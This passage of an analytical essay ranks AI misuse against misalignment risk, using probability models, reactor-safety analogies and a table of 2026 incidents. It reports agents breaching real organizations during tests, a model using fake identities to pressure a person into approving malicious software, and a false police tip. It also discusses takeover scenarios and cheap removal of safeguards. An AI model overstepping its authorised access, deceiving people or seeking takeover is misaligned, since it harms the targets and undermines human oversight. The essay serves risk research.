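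But a better model may not help much where attack is easy. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, someone develops a toxic agent with a protein predictor, and even a much more capable predictor can't easily find a cure. The lead can also shrink if performance in some field reaches a ceiling and smaller developers catch up, although the leaders can still run more copies for defense. A leader loses its lead at once if it publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them. Without rigorous testing, a leader may not discover a dangerous ability until the public already has it.

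Developers who slow down to prevent misalignment may lose some of their lead over rivals. Even if the leader recognizes that its latest model is uncontrollable and never deploys it, the cost of building such a model continues to fall. More developers can afford one each year, so it becomes increasingly likely that one of them will wrongly judge it safe, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A head start therefore only delays this danger, unless somebody uses the time to learn how to control such models.

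### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 showed how leading developers handle early warnings. The table is based on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

| Developer | When | Whose systems its agents entered | Public disclosure | What the developer admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May | Three companies | September 18 | Gemini did it during a misconfigured security test |
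| OpenAI | June 18 | An Australian government portal for health statistics | September 24 | Its models "took actions we did not intend" |
| OpenAI | July 8–13 | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | July 21 | Misaligned behavior, after early warning signs that could have prompted a faster response |
| Anthropic | By July | Three organizations | July 30 | Claude models did it during misconfigured tests |
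| Meta | By August | One company | August 5 | A misconfigured test |

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organizations that its agents might have affected, though the agents did not necessarily break into all of them.

The public learned of the Google and Australian cases three to four months after they happened, about as long as it takes open-weight models to catch up in general capability. Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper asked, and Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Australian one. If other developers hear of a danger that late, much of the head start over open-weight models is already gone.

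Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident was a single run, that is about one in 47,000. A developer with a few hundred runs would consider that rate negligible, but over 47,000 runs it gives a 63 percent chance of at least one incident. The number of runs can matter far more than the number of developers, and a company with many agents can have a problem that a company with few would never notice.

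AISI found a much higher rate in its own security tests, where agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). The agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*), and their targets included "real people and organizations" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI's rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because AISI counted unauthorized actions and Anthropic counted organizations that its models had breached.

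In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic also reported on its review of one of AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 had used fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. The company said it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began," but that its newer models were less likely to act this way.

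By the end of the year, criminals were also launching autonomous attacks. In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built agents that found and exploited software flaws with no human involvement, and had used them against French media, entertainment and education websites. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying Politico's coverage, calls this probably the first fully automated cyberattack. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent trying to obtain the company's cloud credentials.

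A victim can't always tell which kind of attacker it faces. The research lab Transluce found signs that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. The attempts resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them. As more people run agents, it will become harder to tell a criminal's agent from one a careless developer left running.

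### Misaligned, careless or both

The Associated Press reports that many critics blame these incidents on poor security at the companies, while OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to misaligned behavior. These explanations are compatible, because in most cases a developer or its contractor had left an opening and the agent then did something its developer didn't want. If 5 percent of runs leave an opening and agents misbehave in 8 percent of those, 0.4 percent of all runs end in an incident. Better security and better alignment would each lower that rate. At 0.4 percent, 1,000 runs have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one incident.

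The cases differ in how much they reveal about the agents. In Anthropic's three incidents, the test described a fictional scenario and told the models to find a secret hidden on another machine. A model that takes a real company for part of the exercise has made what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, and a human tester with the same instructions might have made it too. The behavior of Mythos 5 in AISI's test is harder to excuse because, according to Anthropic, it continued even after the company told the model it was dealing with real developers.

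Nobody has shown that any of these agents had a lasting aim of its own. They were trying to complete tasks people had given them, which fits Barak's description of current misalignment as bounded. But the instrumental convergence thesis applies to ordinary goals too, and agents that break into a company to do well on a test are a small example of what it predicts.

All three developers that blamed misconfigured tests had used the same supplier to run them, a security start-up called Irregular. Irregular said that Meta's incident involved a problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The three cases are therefore weaker evidence about how often developers fail than three independent cases would be, but better evidence that a shared flaw can affect several leading developers at once.

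These incidents could overstate the danger of ordinary agents, because most of them happened in tests that asked the models to hack something. They could also understate it, since a small company is unlikely to review 141,000 runs or publish what it finds. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that many firms can't see what their agents are doing. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that the risk rises sharply when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and leaves it unattended.

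### More defenders as well

Spread also gives capable AI to people who would use it for protection. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

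A world with many AI systems also has no single point of failure. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss this in a draft paper on the "polarity problem", the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of being ruled by one that shares its values. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will share them. They think the second outcome is probably safer, because humans could have influence as members of a coalition, much as small states do.

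Whether a larger population of AIs is safer depends on how many misaligned ones it takes to cause a catastrophe and how many aligned ones it takes to prevent it. The table shows the chance of avoiding catastrophe under two extreme assumptions about these numbers, if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | Assumption | 1 AI | 10 AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
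| 10% | One misaligned AI causes a catastrophe | 10% | almost none | almost none |
| 10% | One aligned AI prevents a catastrophe | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | One misaligned AI causes a catastrophe | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | One aligned AI prevents a catastrophe | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The first assumption is more plausible when attack is cheap, and the second when defense is cheap. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an intermediate assumption, that humanity is safe if enough of the systems are aligned. They accept that a population of AGIs could fight a long war in which humans die as bystanders, and say that many systems are safer than one only if such wars are unlikely.

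They also model whether several AGIs would survive at all. The first AGI needs time $T_A$ to prepare an attack that permanently disables its rivals. The second starts later, by a lag $T_L$, and then needs time $T_D$ to prepare a defense. The first wins outright if

$$T_A < T_L + T_D$$

Suppose that on average the lag between the first AGI and its rival is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defense takes 3. The first AGI is then almost certain to end up alone. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. But if a defense takes longer to prepare than an attack, the first AGI wins even if its rival started at the same moment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that defense is likely to take longer, at least where both sides have made only small investments, and that the lag is also likely to exceed the time an attack takes.

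An advantage for attackers makes it less likely that many AGIs will survive to balance one another, so someone who believes the first premise of the ranking argument can't rely on the benefits of having many AGIs. In a field where defense is easy, though, spread could make the world safer overall.

### If every AI obeyed its owner

Seth Herd, who doubted that layered defenses would hold against a superintelligence, argues that the spread of AGI could be fatal even if developers solve alignment. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' instructions, partly because this is easier than giving them good values and partly because the people in charge like power. The owners of the first AGI could then use it to stop anyone else from building one, known as a pivotal act. Herd thinks they probably won't, because the attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, or because the idea might frighten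 them.

The number of AGIs that can improve themselves would then grow until one owner ordered their AGI to hide, become more capable and take over. Herd compares the situation to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which the first to attack probably wins. If each owner had an independent 1 percent chance per year of giving that order, the yearly risk would be about 9 percent with nine owners, the number of states with nuclear weapons today, and 63 percent with a hundred. This would be misuse because a person would direct the attack, and alignment would only make the AI better at carrying it out.

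One reader objected that the argument undermines itself, because striking first can bring lasting control only if a pivotal act is feasible. Another replied that a pivotal act can be feasible but so difficult that cautious owners put it off until a more ruthless one tries it. A third doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology. Others suggested that superhuman advisers would steer their owners toward cooperation, or that more participants would mean more deterrence, since everyone else could unite against an aggressor.

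But an owner whose AI has hidden itself well might escape such deterrence. Herd acknowledges good arguments that his scenario isn't inevitable, but he found none of the readers' suggestions workable. He thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AGIs find ways to cooperate that people haven't thought of. He hopes the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will recognize the danger and agree to stop further spread while there are still only a few owners.

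## When the shared assumption cancels out of the comparison

Cheap attacks and the wide spread of AI can each raise the risk from rogue AI as well as the risk from people. Whether they change the ranking of misuse and misalignment depends partly on arithmetic, which a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate.

Let $\lambda$ be the expected number of serious attempts over some period, and let $q$ be the chance that any one attempt gets past the defenses and causes a catastrophe. The estimates for misuse and misalignment both contain $q$, so it is the shared term. If attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

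$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda q}$$

Here $\lambda q$ is the expected number of successful attempts, and $e^{-\lambda q}$ is the chance that there are none. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of independent events when their average rate is known. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts the Poisson model among the widely accepted ways to estimate the frequency of events that could start a reactor accident. The model may fit attackers less well, since they can copy one another.

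Suppose that people make two serious attempts on average and rogue AI systems make one.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Risk from misuse | Risk from rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 45.1% | 25.9% |

When $q$ rises from 1 to 10 percent, both risks rise more than ninefold and misuse remains the larger. Misuse is the larger risk whenever $\lambda_H q > \lambda_A q$, where $H$ stands for humans and $A$ for AI, and $q$ cancels from both sides. Someone who becomes convinced that attack is cheap should therefore raise both estimates but has no reason to change their order. The ratio between the risks shrinks as $q$ grows, however, because neither can exceed 100 percent.

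The assumption can cancel out even if people and AI systems aren't equally good at attacking. If a rogue AI were twice as likely as a person to succeed with each attempt, the two risks in the example would be equal. They would stay equal if cheaper attack multiplied both chances of success by the same factor.

The assumption cancels out only if cheaper attack raises the number of human and AI attempts by the same proportion, and it might not. More people can try an attack when it costs less, and an AI system that had been waiting because its odds were poor might also decide to act. Suppose that $q$ is 10 percent and that cheaper attack raises the number of human attempts from 2 to 4 but the number of AI attempts from 1 to 5. The risks are then 33.0 percent for misuse and 39.3 percent for rogue AI. If human attempts instead rise to 10 and AI attempts only to 1.5, the risks are 63.2 and 13.9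 percent. There is little evidence about which kind of attempt would increase by the larger proportion.

### When takeover has to beat two defenses

A rogue AI that wants to take over needs more than a weapon, because it has to keep running and stay in control afterward. Suppose it must beat two defenses, such as a country's protection against a new virus and the people who could cut off the AI's electricity. If each defense fails independently with probability $q$, a takeover succeeds with probability $q^2$. A terrorist who only wants to kill has to beat just one defense, so the attack succeeds with probability $q$.

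Tripling $q$ then triples the expected number of misuse catastrophes but multiplies the expected number of takeovers by nine. With two human attempts and one AI attempt, raising $q$ from 10 to 30 percent increases the risk of misuse from 18.1 to 45.1 percent and the risk of takeover from 1.0 to 8.6 percent. Misuse is still the larger risk, but it falls from about 18 times the takeover risk to about 5 times.

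The order can change if rogue AI systems make more attempts than people do. Takeover is the larger risk when

$$\lambda_A q^2 > \lambda_H q, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_A}$$

With ten AI attempts and two human attempts, the order changes at a $q$ of 20 percent.

| Chance that each defense fails | Risk from misuse | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.1% | 9.5% |
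| 20% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 30% | 45.1% | 59.3% |

In this case, believing that attack is easier than defense is a reason to rank misalignment higher. People who cite this belief as a reason to rank misuse first have the effect backwards, at least for takeover. Someone who trusts the defenses has a better case for worrying mainly about misuse.

The result depends on the second defense weakening for the same reason as the first, which might not happen. Whether an AI could run the power grid without people depends on robots and factories, and making a virus cheaper provides neither. If the chance of getting past the second defense is 50 percent however cheap attack becomes, takeovers succeed with chance $q/2$, and the shared term cancels again.

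Human attackers can also need the extra defense. A would-be dictator who uses AI to stage a coup has to survive and hold power, so the $q^2$ formula may describe him better than it describes an AI that only causes havoc. The formula used for each attacker should depend on that attacker's goal.

### When later developers are more careless

The spread of AI can also change which risk is larger, even if $q$ stays the same. Suppose that ten organizations hold a dangerous system. Each adds an expected 0.02 serious attempts by people, such as its staff or users, and 0.005 by a system that escapes control, for totals of 0.2 human attempts and 0.05 AI attempts. Ninety more organizations then acquire comparable systems. Their people are no more malicious, so each also adds 0.02 human attempts, but the organizations are more careless, so each adds 0.03 AI attempts. The table shows the risks when $q$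 is 10 percent.

| Holders | Expected human attempts | Expected AI attempts | Risk from misuse | Risk from rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.75 | 18.1% | 24.0% |

With 10 holders, the risk from misuse is four times the risk from rogue AI, but with 100 holders it is the smaller of the two. Both risks are much larger with 100 holders than with 10. The order changes at 25 holders for any value of $q$, because $q$ cancels. The ranking changes because there are more careless developers, and cheap attack only makes both risks worse.

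This example makes the strong assumption that the later holders are more careless but not more malicious. The organizations that build the most advanced systems can vet their employees, while anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who would fail that vetting. If each of the ninety later holders added 0.04 human attempts instead of 0.02, there would be 3.8 human attempts in all, and the risk of misuse would be 31.6 percent, well above the 24.0 percent for rogue AI.

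Spread therefore shifts the comparison toward misuse only if it adds people who would attempt mass harm faster than it adds AI systems that would. The incidents of 2026 help little in estimating how fast it adds such systems, because breaking into a company is very different from attempting a catastrophe.

### When the systems share a flaw

The figure of 24.0 percent also assumes that the systems fail independently. Suppose instead that the ninety later organizations all run copies of one open-weight model, and that there is a 3 percent chance the model has a flaw that would lead every copy to make a serious attempt. Without the flaw, none of them would. The expected number of AI attempts from these organizations is still 2.7 (3 percent of 90), but the chance of any attempt is only 3 percent, because either every copy makes one or none does.

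Adding the small risk from the original ten developers brings the total risk from rogue AI to about 3.5 percent, so misuse, at 18.1 percent, is again the much larger risk. If the number of holders grew to 1,000 and the other assumptions stayed the same, the risk of misuse would reach 86.5 percent, while the risk from rogue AI would stay at about 3.5 percent. A shared flaw therefore stops the risk from rogue AI from growing with the number of holders, but it also makes a failure worse.

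Human attempts can bunch together in the same way. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone publishes instructions for a new attack and 20 people try it, and a 90 percent chance that nobody tries anything. The expected number of attempts is still two, but when $q$ is 10 percent, the risk of misuse falls from 18.1 to 8.8 percent, slightly below the 9.5 percent risk from a single expected AI attempt. When $q$ is 1 percent, however, the bunched human attempts give a risk of 1.8 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for the AI. Bunching lowers the risk because most of the 20 attempts are redundant if one or two would have been enough, and this redundancy is greater when attack is easy. So bunching can also make the order of the two risks depend on $q$.

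### Two possible worlds

So far $q$ has been a known number. But nobody knows whether attack is much cheaper than defense, and this uncertainty affects both estimates. A simple model of it has two equally likely worlds, one that favors attackers and one that favors defenders.

| | Attack-favoring world | Defense-favoring world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse catastrophe | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Misalignment catastrophe | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
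| At least one of them | 44% | 3.0% | 23.5% |
| Both | 6% | 0.02% | 3.0% |

The two catastrophes are independent within each world, but anyone who doesn't know which world they live in should not treat them as independent. Multiplying the average probabilities would give a 24.8 percent chance of at least one catastrophe and a 1.7 percent chance of both. The correct figures are 23.5 and 3.0 percent, because the catastrophes tend to occur in the same world.

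Suppose that new evidence makes the attack-favoring world three times as likely as the defense-favoring one. For example, a city might test its defenses with a harmless stand-in for a virus and find that they fail badly. The average for misuse rises from 16 to 23 percent, and the average for misalignment from 10.5 to 15.3 percent. Both grow by a little under half, so misuse is still about 1.5 times as large.

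A person who read about the failed test and thought only of terrorists would raise the misuse estimate to 23 percent, mistakenly leave misalignment at 10.5 percent, and conclude that misuse was now 2.2 times as large. The evidence would seem to strengthen the case for ranking misuse first, although it did not change the ranking.

Evidence about the attackers themselves can change the comparison. If researchers found good reason to think that AI systems rarely develop long-term aims, the misalignment estimate might halve in both worlds, to an average of 5.3 percent. The misuse estimate would stay at 16 percent, making it three times as large. Evidence that very few people want mass harm would shift the comparison toward misalignment.

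The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some evidence on what would change the minds of a group concerned about AI and a group that is skeptical. For the concerned group, the most informative questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research. For the skeptics, they tended to be about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

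In the model, answers about alignment and power-seeking would change the expected number of AI attempts, while answers about lethal technologies would mostly change $q$. A cheap new weapon could therefore make the skeptics much more worried about AI as a whole without giving them a reason to change their view of whether people or machines were more likely to use it. However, FRI's participants were judging the risk from AI in general, not comparing misuse with misalignment.

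Information about $q$ does affect the ranking if the two risks are ordered differently in the two worlds. Suppose the attack-favoring world has a 20 percent risk from misuse and a 30 percent risk from misalignment, perhaps because takeover needs to beat two defenses, while the defense-favoring world still has risks of 2 percent from misuse and 1 percent from misalignment. Misalignment is then the larger risk on average if the attack-favoring world has more than a one in eleven chance of being real. Learning about the offense-defense balance could then settle the ranking, and people who rank the risks differently could be disagreeing only about $q$.

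### What the averages hide

The risk of misuse is either 30 percent or 2 percent, so an average of 16 percent describes neither world. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in the Future Fund's essay contest, raises this problem for estimates of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Its best estimate of that risk is about 1.6 percent, far below the fund's 15 percent. But its main point is that "means are misleading" when an estimate multiplies several conditional probabilities that are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

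That way of putting it also has a drawback. Suppose the defense-favoring world is four times as likely as the attack-favoring one. Then we probably live in a world where the risk of misuse is only 2 percent, but the average risk is 7.6 percent, and about four-fifths of that comes from the less likely world. A government that prepared only for the probable case would ignore most of the risk. The NRC's guidance on reactors avoids this mistake by comparing average risks with its safety limits. Under the guidance, analysts should also report the uncertainty around the average, so that nobody mistakes the average for a measurement.

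For ranking the two risks, the most useful information is often how the estimates vary together. Two people could both put misuse at 16 percent and misalignment at 10.5 percent, but one might think both estimates depend on the same facts about defense, while the other might think they are unrelated. They would agree on the ranking today but react differently to the city's failed test.

The dependence also affects how much each danger contributes to the total. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that larger risks matter disproportionately, and even more so when risks are correlated. In the two-world example, removing misuse entirely would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe from 23.5 to 10.5 percent, a fall of 13.0 points. Removing misalignment would lower it to 16 percent, a fall of 7.5 points. The risk from misuse is about 1.5 times as large as the risk from misalignment,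 but removing it would lower the total by 1.7 times as much. If the risks were independent, removing misuse would lower the total by 1.6 times as much.

The effect comes from cases where both catastrophes would happen. Removing only one danger doesn't help in those cases, and they make up a larger share of the smaller risk than of the larger one. They are rare when both risks are low, so in the defense-favoring world, where misuse is twice as likely as misalignment, removing misuse is worth almost exactly twice as much as removing misalignment. Adam Elga, a philosopher who has worked on combining risks, agreed in an online discussion that the counterintuitive effects make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and he noted that Ord says so too. The interaction therefore matters mainly to people who think both risks are substantial.

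### A lesson from reactor safety

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have dealt with a similar problem, which they call the state-of-knowledge correlation. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, says in its 2008 guidance that it arises when analysts use the same information to estimate the chances of several failures. For example, an analyst may know how often one pump fails only from the records of all similar pumps. If those records make the pumps look too reliable, the estimated chance of failure will be too low for every such pump in the plant. The NRC says the correlation is important when the same data are used to estimate the probabilities of two or more events.

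The problem appears when an accident requires two pumps to fail. Multiplying the average chance of failure by itself gives too low a figure, because the average of a square is larger than the square of an average:

$$E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \text{Var}(q)$$

$E$ stands for the average over everything the analyst thinks possible, and $\text{Var}(q)$, the variance, measures how widely those possibilities are spread.

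The same formula applies to a takeover that must beat two defenses. Suppose that $q$ is equally likely to be 2 or 18 percent. Its average is 10 percent, which gives 1 percent when squared. But the chance of beating both defenses is 0.04 percent in one case and 3.24 percent in the other, which averages 1.64 percent. With three defenses, the average would be 0.29 percent, nearly three times the 0.1 percent that comes from cubing the average of $q$. The misuse estimate needs no such correction when $q$ is small, because the expected number of misuse catastrophes depends on $q$ and not on its square. Uncertainty about the offense-defense balance is therefore a reason to raise the takeover estimate relative to the misuse estimate, even if the best guess about $q$ stays the same.

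EPRI's guidance shows how quickly this correction can grow. It expresses uncertainty as an error factor, roughly the ratio of a pessimistic value to the middle one. At an error factor of 3, the correction adds 10 percent to the total risk when accidents that need two correlated failures make up about 18 percent of the uncorrected total. At an error factor of 10, a share of about 2 percent is enough. If the accidents need three correlated failures, about 3 percent is enough even at an error factor of 3.

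In the reactor models EPRI examined, the correction usually added less than 10 percent to the frequency of core damage, because most accidents in a large model don't depend on several similar parts failing together. EPRI found that the correction can be significant for particular accidents that do, such as those in which several valves rupture at once. A takeover estimate based on $q^2$ resembles those accidents, since all of it comes from two failures that depend on the same unknown. With an error factor of 10 and the type of distribution EPRI uses, the correct average of $q^2$ would be about seven times the square of the average $q$.

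In *What are the odds?* (2025), the philosopher Marco Grossi reaches a related conclusion about estimates of human survival. He comments on *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Their model resembles the "Swiss cheese" models of accident research, in which a disaster happens only if it gets through a hole in every layer of protection. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should think doom more likely than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to one another. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, which is a reason not to treat exact figures like those above as forecasts.

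Estimates of takeover can still be too high despite the correlation. If someone's best guess about $q$ is twice the true value, they will overestimate misuse about twofold but takeover fourfold. The error grows with the number of steps, so a chain of six steps, each estimated at twice its true probability, gives a total 64 times too high. The correction for the state-of-knowledge correlation assumes that the person's range of possible values is reasonable.

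EPRI notes that the correlation weakens as analysts collect separate data for different uses of a component, such as pumps in different systems. The same should be true of $q$, which the two estimates share only to the extent that they involve the same methods of attack. If terrorists would rely on viruses and rogue AI systems on hacking, the estimates contain different quantities, and evidence about one has little bearing on the other. A world could easily have poor protection against viruses and good computer security. In that world, misuse would be the larger risk partly because of the offense-defense balance, and the two quantities would not cancel.

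### If misuse becomes possible first

The LessWrong post that ranks misuse above misalignment predicts that AI will be able to help murderers before it can escape from its developers. There is good reason to expect this order, because a person can supply what the system lacks, such as money, a laboratory, a pair of hands and the patience to keep trying for a year. The system only has to do the part that the person can't. A rogue AI has to get all these things for itself without being switched off.

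For the worst catastrophes, though, the dangers from misuse and misalignment might arrive close together. A system that helps someone kill thousands may be far too weak to threaten humanity by itself. But one that could help a single person kill everyone might also be capable enough to act on its own. The order has also been less clear on a small scale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months before Google reported the fully automated attacks by Russian-speaking hackers. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, so this is only weak evidence about catastrophes.

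If misuse becomes possible earlier, the ranking will depend on the period the estimates cover. Suppose people make 0.2 serious attempts a year from now on, while rogue AI systems make none for four years and then 0.3 a year. With $q$ at 10 percent, the risks are as follows.

| Period | Risk from misuse | Risk from rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 12 years | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| 20 years | 33.0% | 38.1% |

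Two people can agree on every fact and still rank misuse and misalignment differently if one plans for five years and the other for twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its concerned and skeptical groups disagreed less when they considered longer periods. A ranking is hard to assess without a date, and "misuse comes first" is a separate claim from "misuse is larger."

The post's author also argues that the chance of an early misuse catastrophe lowers the risk from misalignment. Suppose that the 20 and 1 percent figures for misalignment in the two worlds apply only if misuse hasn't already caused a catastrophe, and that any misuse catastrophe rules out a later one from misalignment. The average misalignment risk then falls from 10.5 to 7.5 percent. This is a larger fall than if the two risks were independent, which would give 8.8 percent, because misuse catastrophes are concentrated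 in the world where misalignment is also more dangerous. But if only one misuse catastrophe in ten were severe enough to prevent a later one from misalignment, the average would fall only to 10.2 percent.

Survivors of the other nine would have reason to worry more about misalignment than before. A misuse catastrophe is much more likely in the attack-favoring world, so if one happened, the chance of living in that world would rise from 50 to 94 percent, and the estimate for misalignment would rise from 10.5 to 18.8 percent. If the period in which misuse was possible passed without a catastrophe, the misalignment estimate would fall to 8.9 percent. People would learn less from a quiet period because it is fairly likely in both worlds.

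These figures assume that the catastrophe changes only what people know, but it would also change the world. Brennan's *Combination existential risks* (2019) points out that extinctions of other animals often have several causes, and that one event can allow an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a man-made pandemic killed many of the people who maintain computer security and monitor AI systems, and this doubled $q$ for later attacks from 10 to 20 percent. With one expected AI attempt, the risk from rogue AI would rise from 9.5 to 18.1 percent. If governments instead responded to the pandemic with strict controls on advanced AI, and these halved the number of expected attempts, the risk would fall to 4.9 percent.

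## Whether to rank the two risks, merge them or defend against both at once

Ranking misuse and misalignment requires numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how many serious attempts each would produce. Some writers set the comparison aside because they think both dangers have the same source or that the same defenses work against both. Others warn that treating the dangers as one hides a trade-off, since a measure that reduces misalignment can make misuse easier.

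### Power, whoever holds it

In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, whether people or machines use it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity. ASI might find such a recipe centuries early and put it within reach of people with little training. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, the kind of organism that Buterin admits his biological defenses don't cover. Another is a simple nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it.

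Nielsen treats a takeover by rogue ASI as one instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long, and extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

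Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

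A weapon can be a black ball without being easy to make. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one. If it is a single small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after one release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

A single label may not be enough, because Bostrom himself describes four ways a world can be vulnerable. The table adds an AI case to each.

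| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | A similar case with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear bombs | The few people who want mass destruction can cause it | A terrorist designs a pathogen with AI |
| A safe first strike | Powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon | A state attacks before a rival's AI pulls ahead |
| Worse global warming | Many small, profitable harms add up | Thousands of companies hand control to AI, a little at a time |
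| A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Bad luck, even if everyone cooperates | Every developer trusts a method with an unnoticed flaw |

A developer that suspects its system might escape, but releases it because a rival is close behind, doesn't belong in the last row. Bostrom discusses a similar case from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. If they had shown a 1 percent chance, the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb. Bostrom groups this case with the first strike because rivalry would have driven the decision. He recommends stronger ways of settling international disputes to address dangerous rivalry, whereas he thinks the world would need real-time surveillance everywhere to guard against easy mass destruction in general.

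Another remedy, changing the motives of potential attackers, might work better on AI systems than on people. Bostrom sees only limited promise in changing the range of human motives so that nobody wants destruction. But developers do shape the aims of AI systems, however imperfectly, and alignment researchers try to do it well. Anyone deciding whether to fund that research needs a separate estimate of how many attacks AI systems would start.

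### Does alignment work speed up the danger?

Nielsen thinks the usual focus on rogue machines has done harm in two ways. People who find rogue machines implausible conclude that AI poses no existential risk. People who take them seriously go into alignment research, which makes AI products more attractive and brings dangerous capabilities closer.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the kinds of answers people rate highly. Paul Christiano, who later wrote about strategy-stealing, developed it in the 2010s as a way to align AI. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products ever, which helped start a race for ASI. Militaries or criminals can also adapt it for systems with fewer ethical limits. Undoing a developer's safeguards can be cheap as well. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues needed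 only a few hundred dollars to make an open-weight model much more helpful with pandemic agents.

Whether alignment work does more harm than good on this account depends on how many attacks it prevents and how much time defenders lose to it. Suppose people make two serious attempts and rogue AI systems make three, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The risk of at least one catastrophe is then 39.3 percent. If alignment work prevents two of the AI attempts, the risk falls to 25.9 percent. But if it also speeds up AI so much that defenses are less ready, each remaining attempt is more likely to succeed, and the benefit disappears once that chance reaches 16.7 percent. For someone who expects almost no AI attempts, a much smaller loss of time would make alignment work harmful.

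In a June 2025 postscript to his essay, Nielsen responded to readers who asked whether he wanted uncontrolled ASI. He said that control is a subsidiary goal, as arm strength is for a swimmer, who needs strong arms but will swim badly after training nothing else. He considers safety a property of a system in a particular environment, so people cannot make matches safe, for example, without also changing how they build houses.

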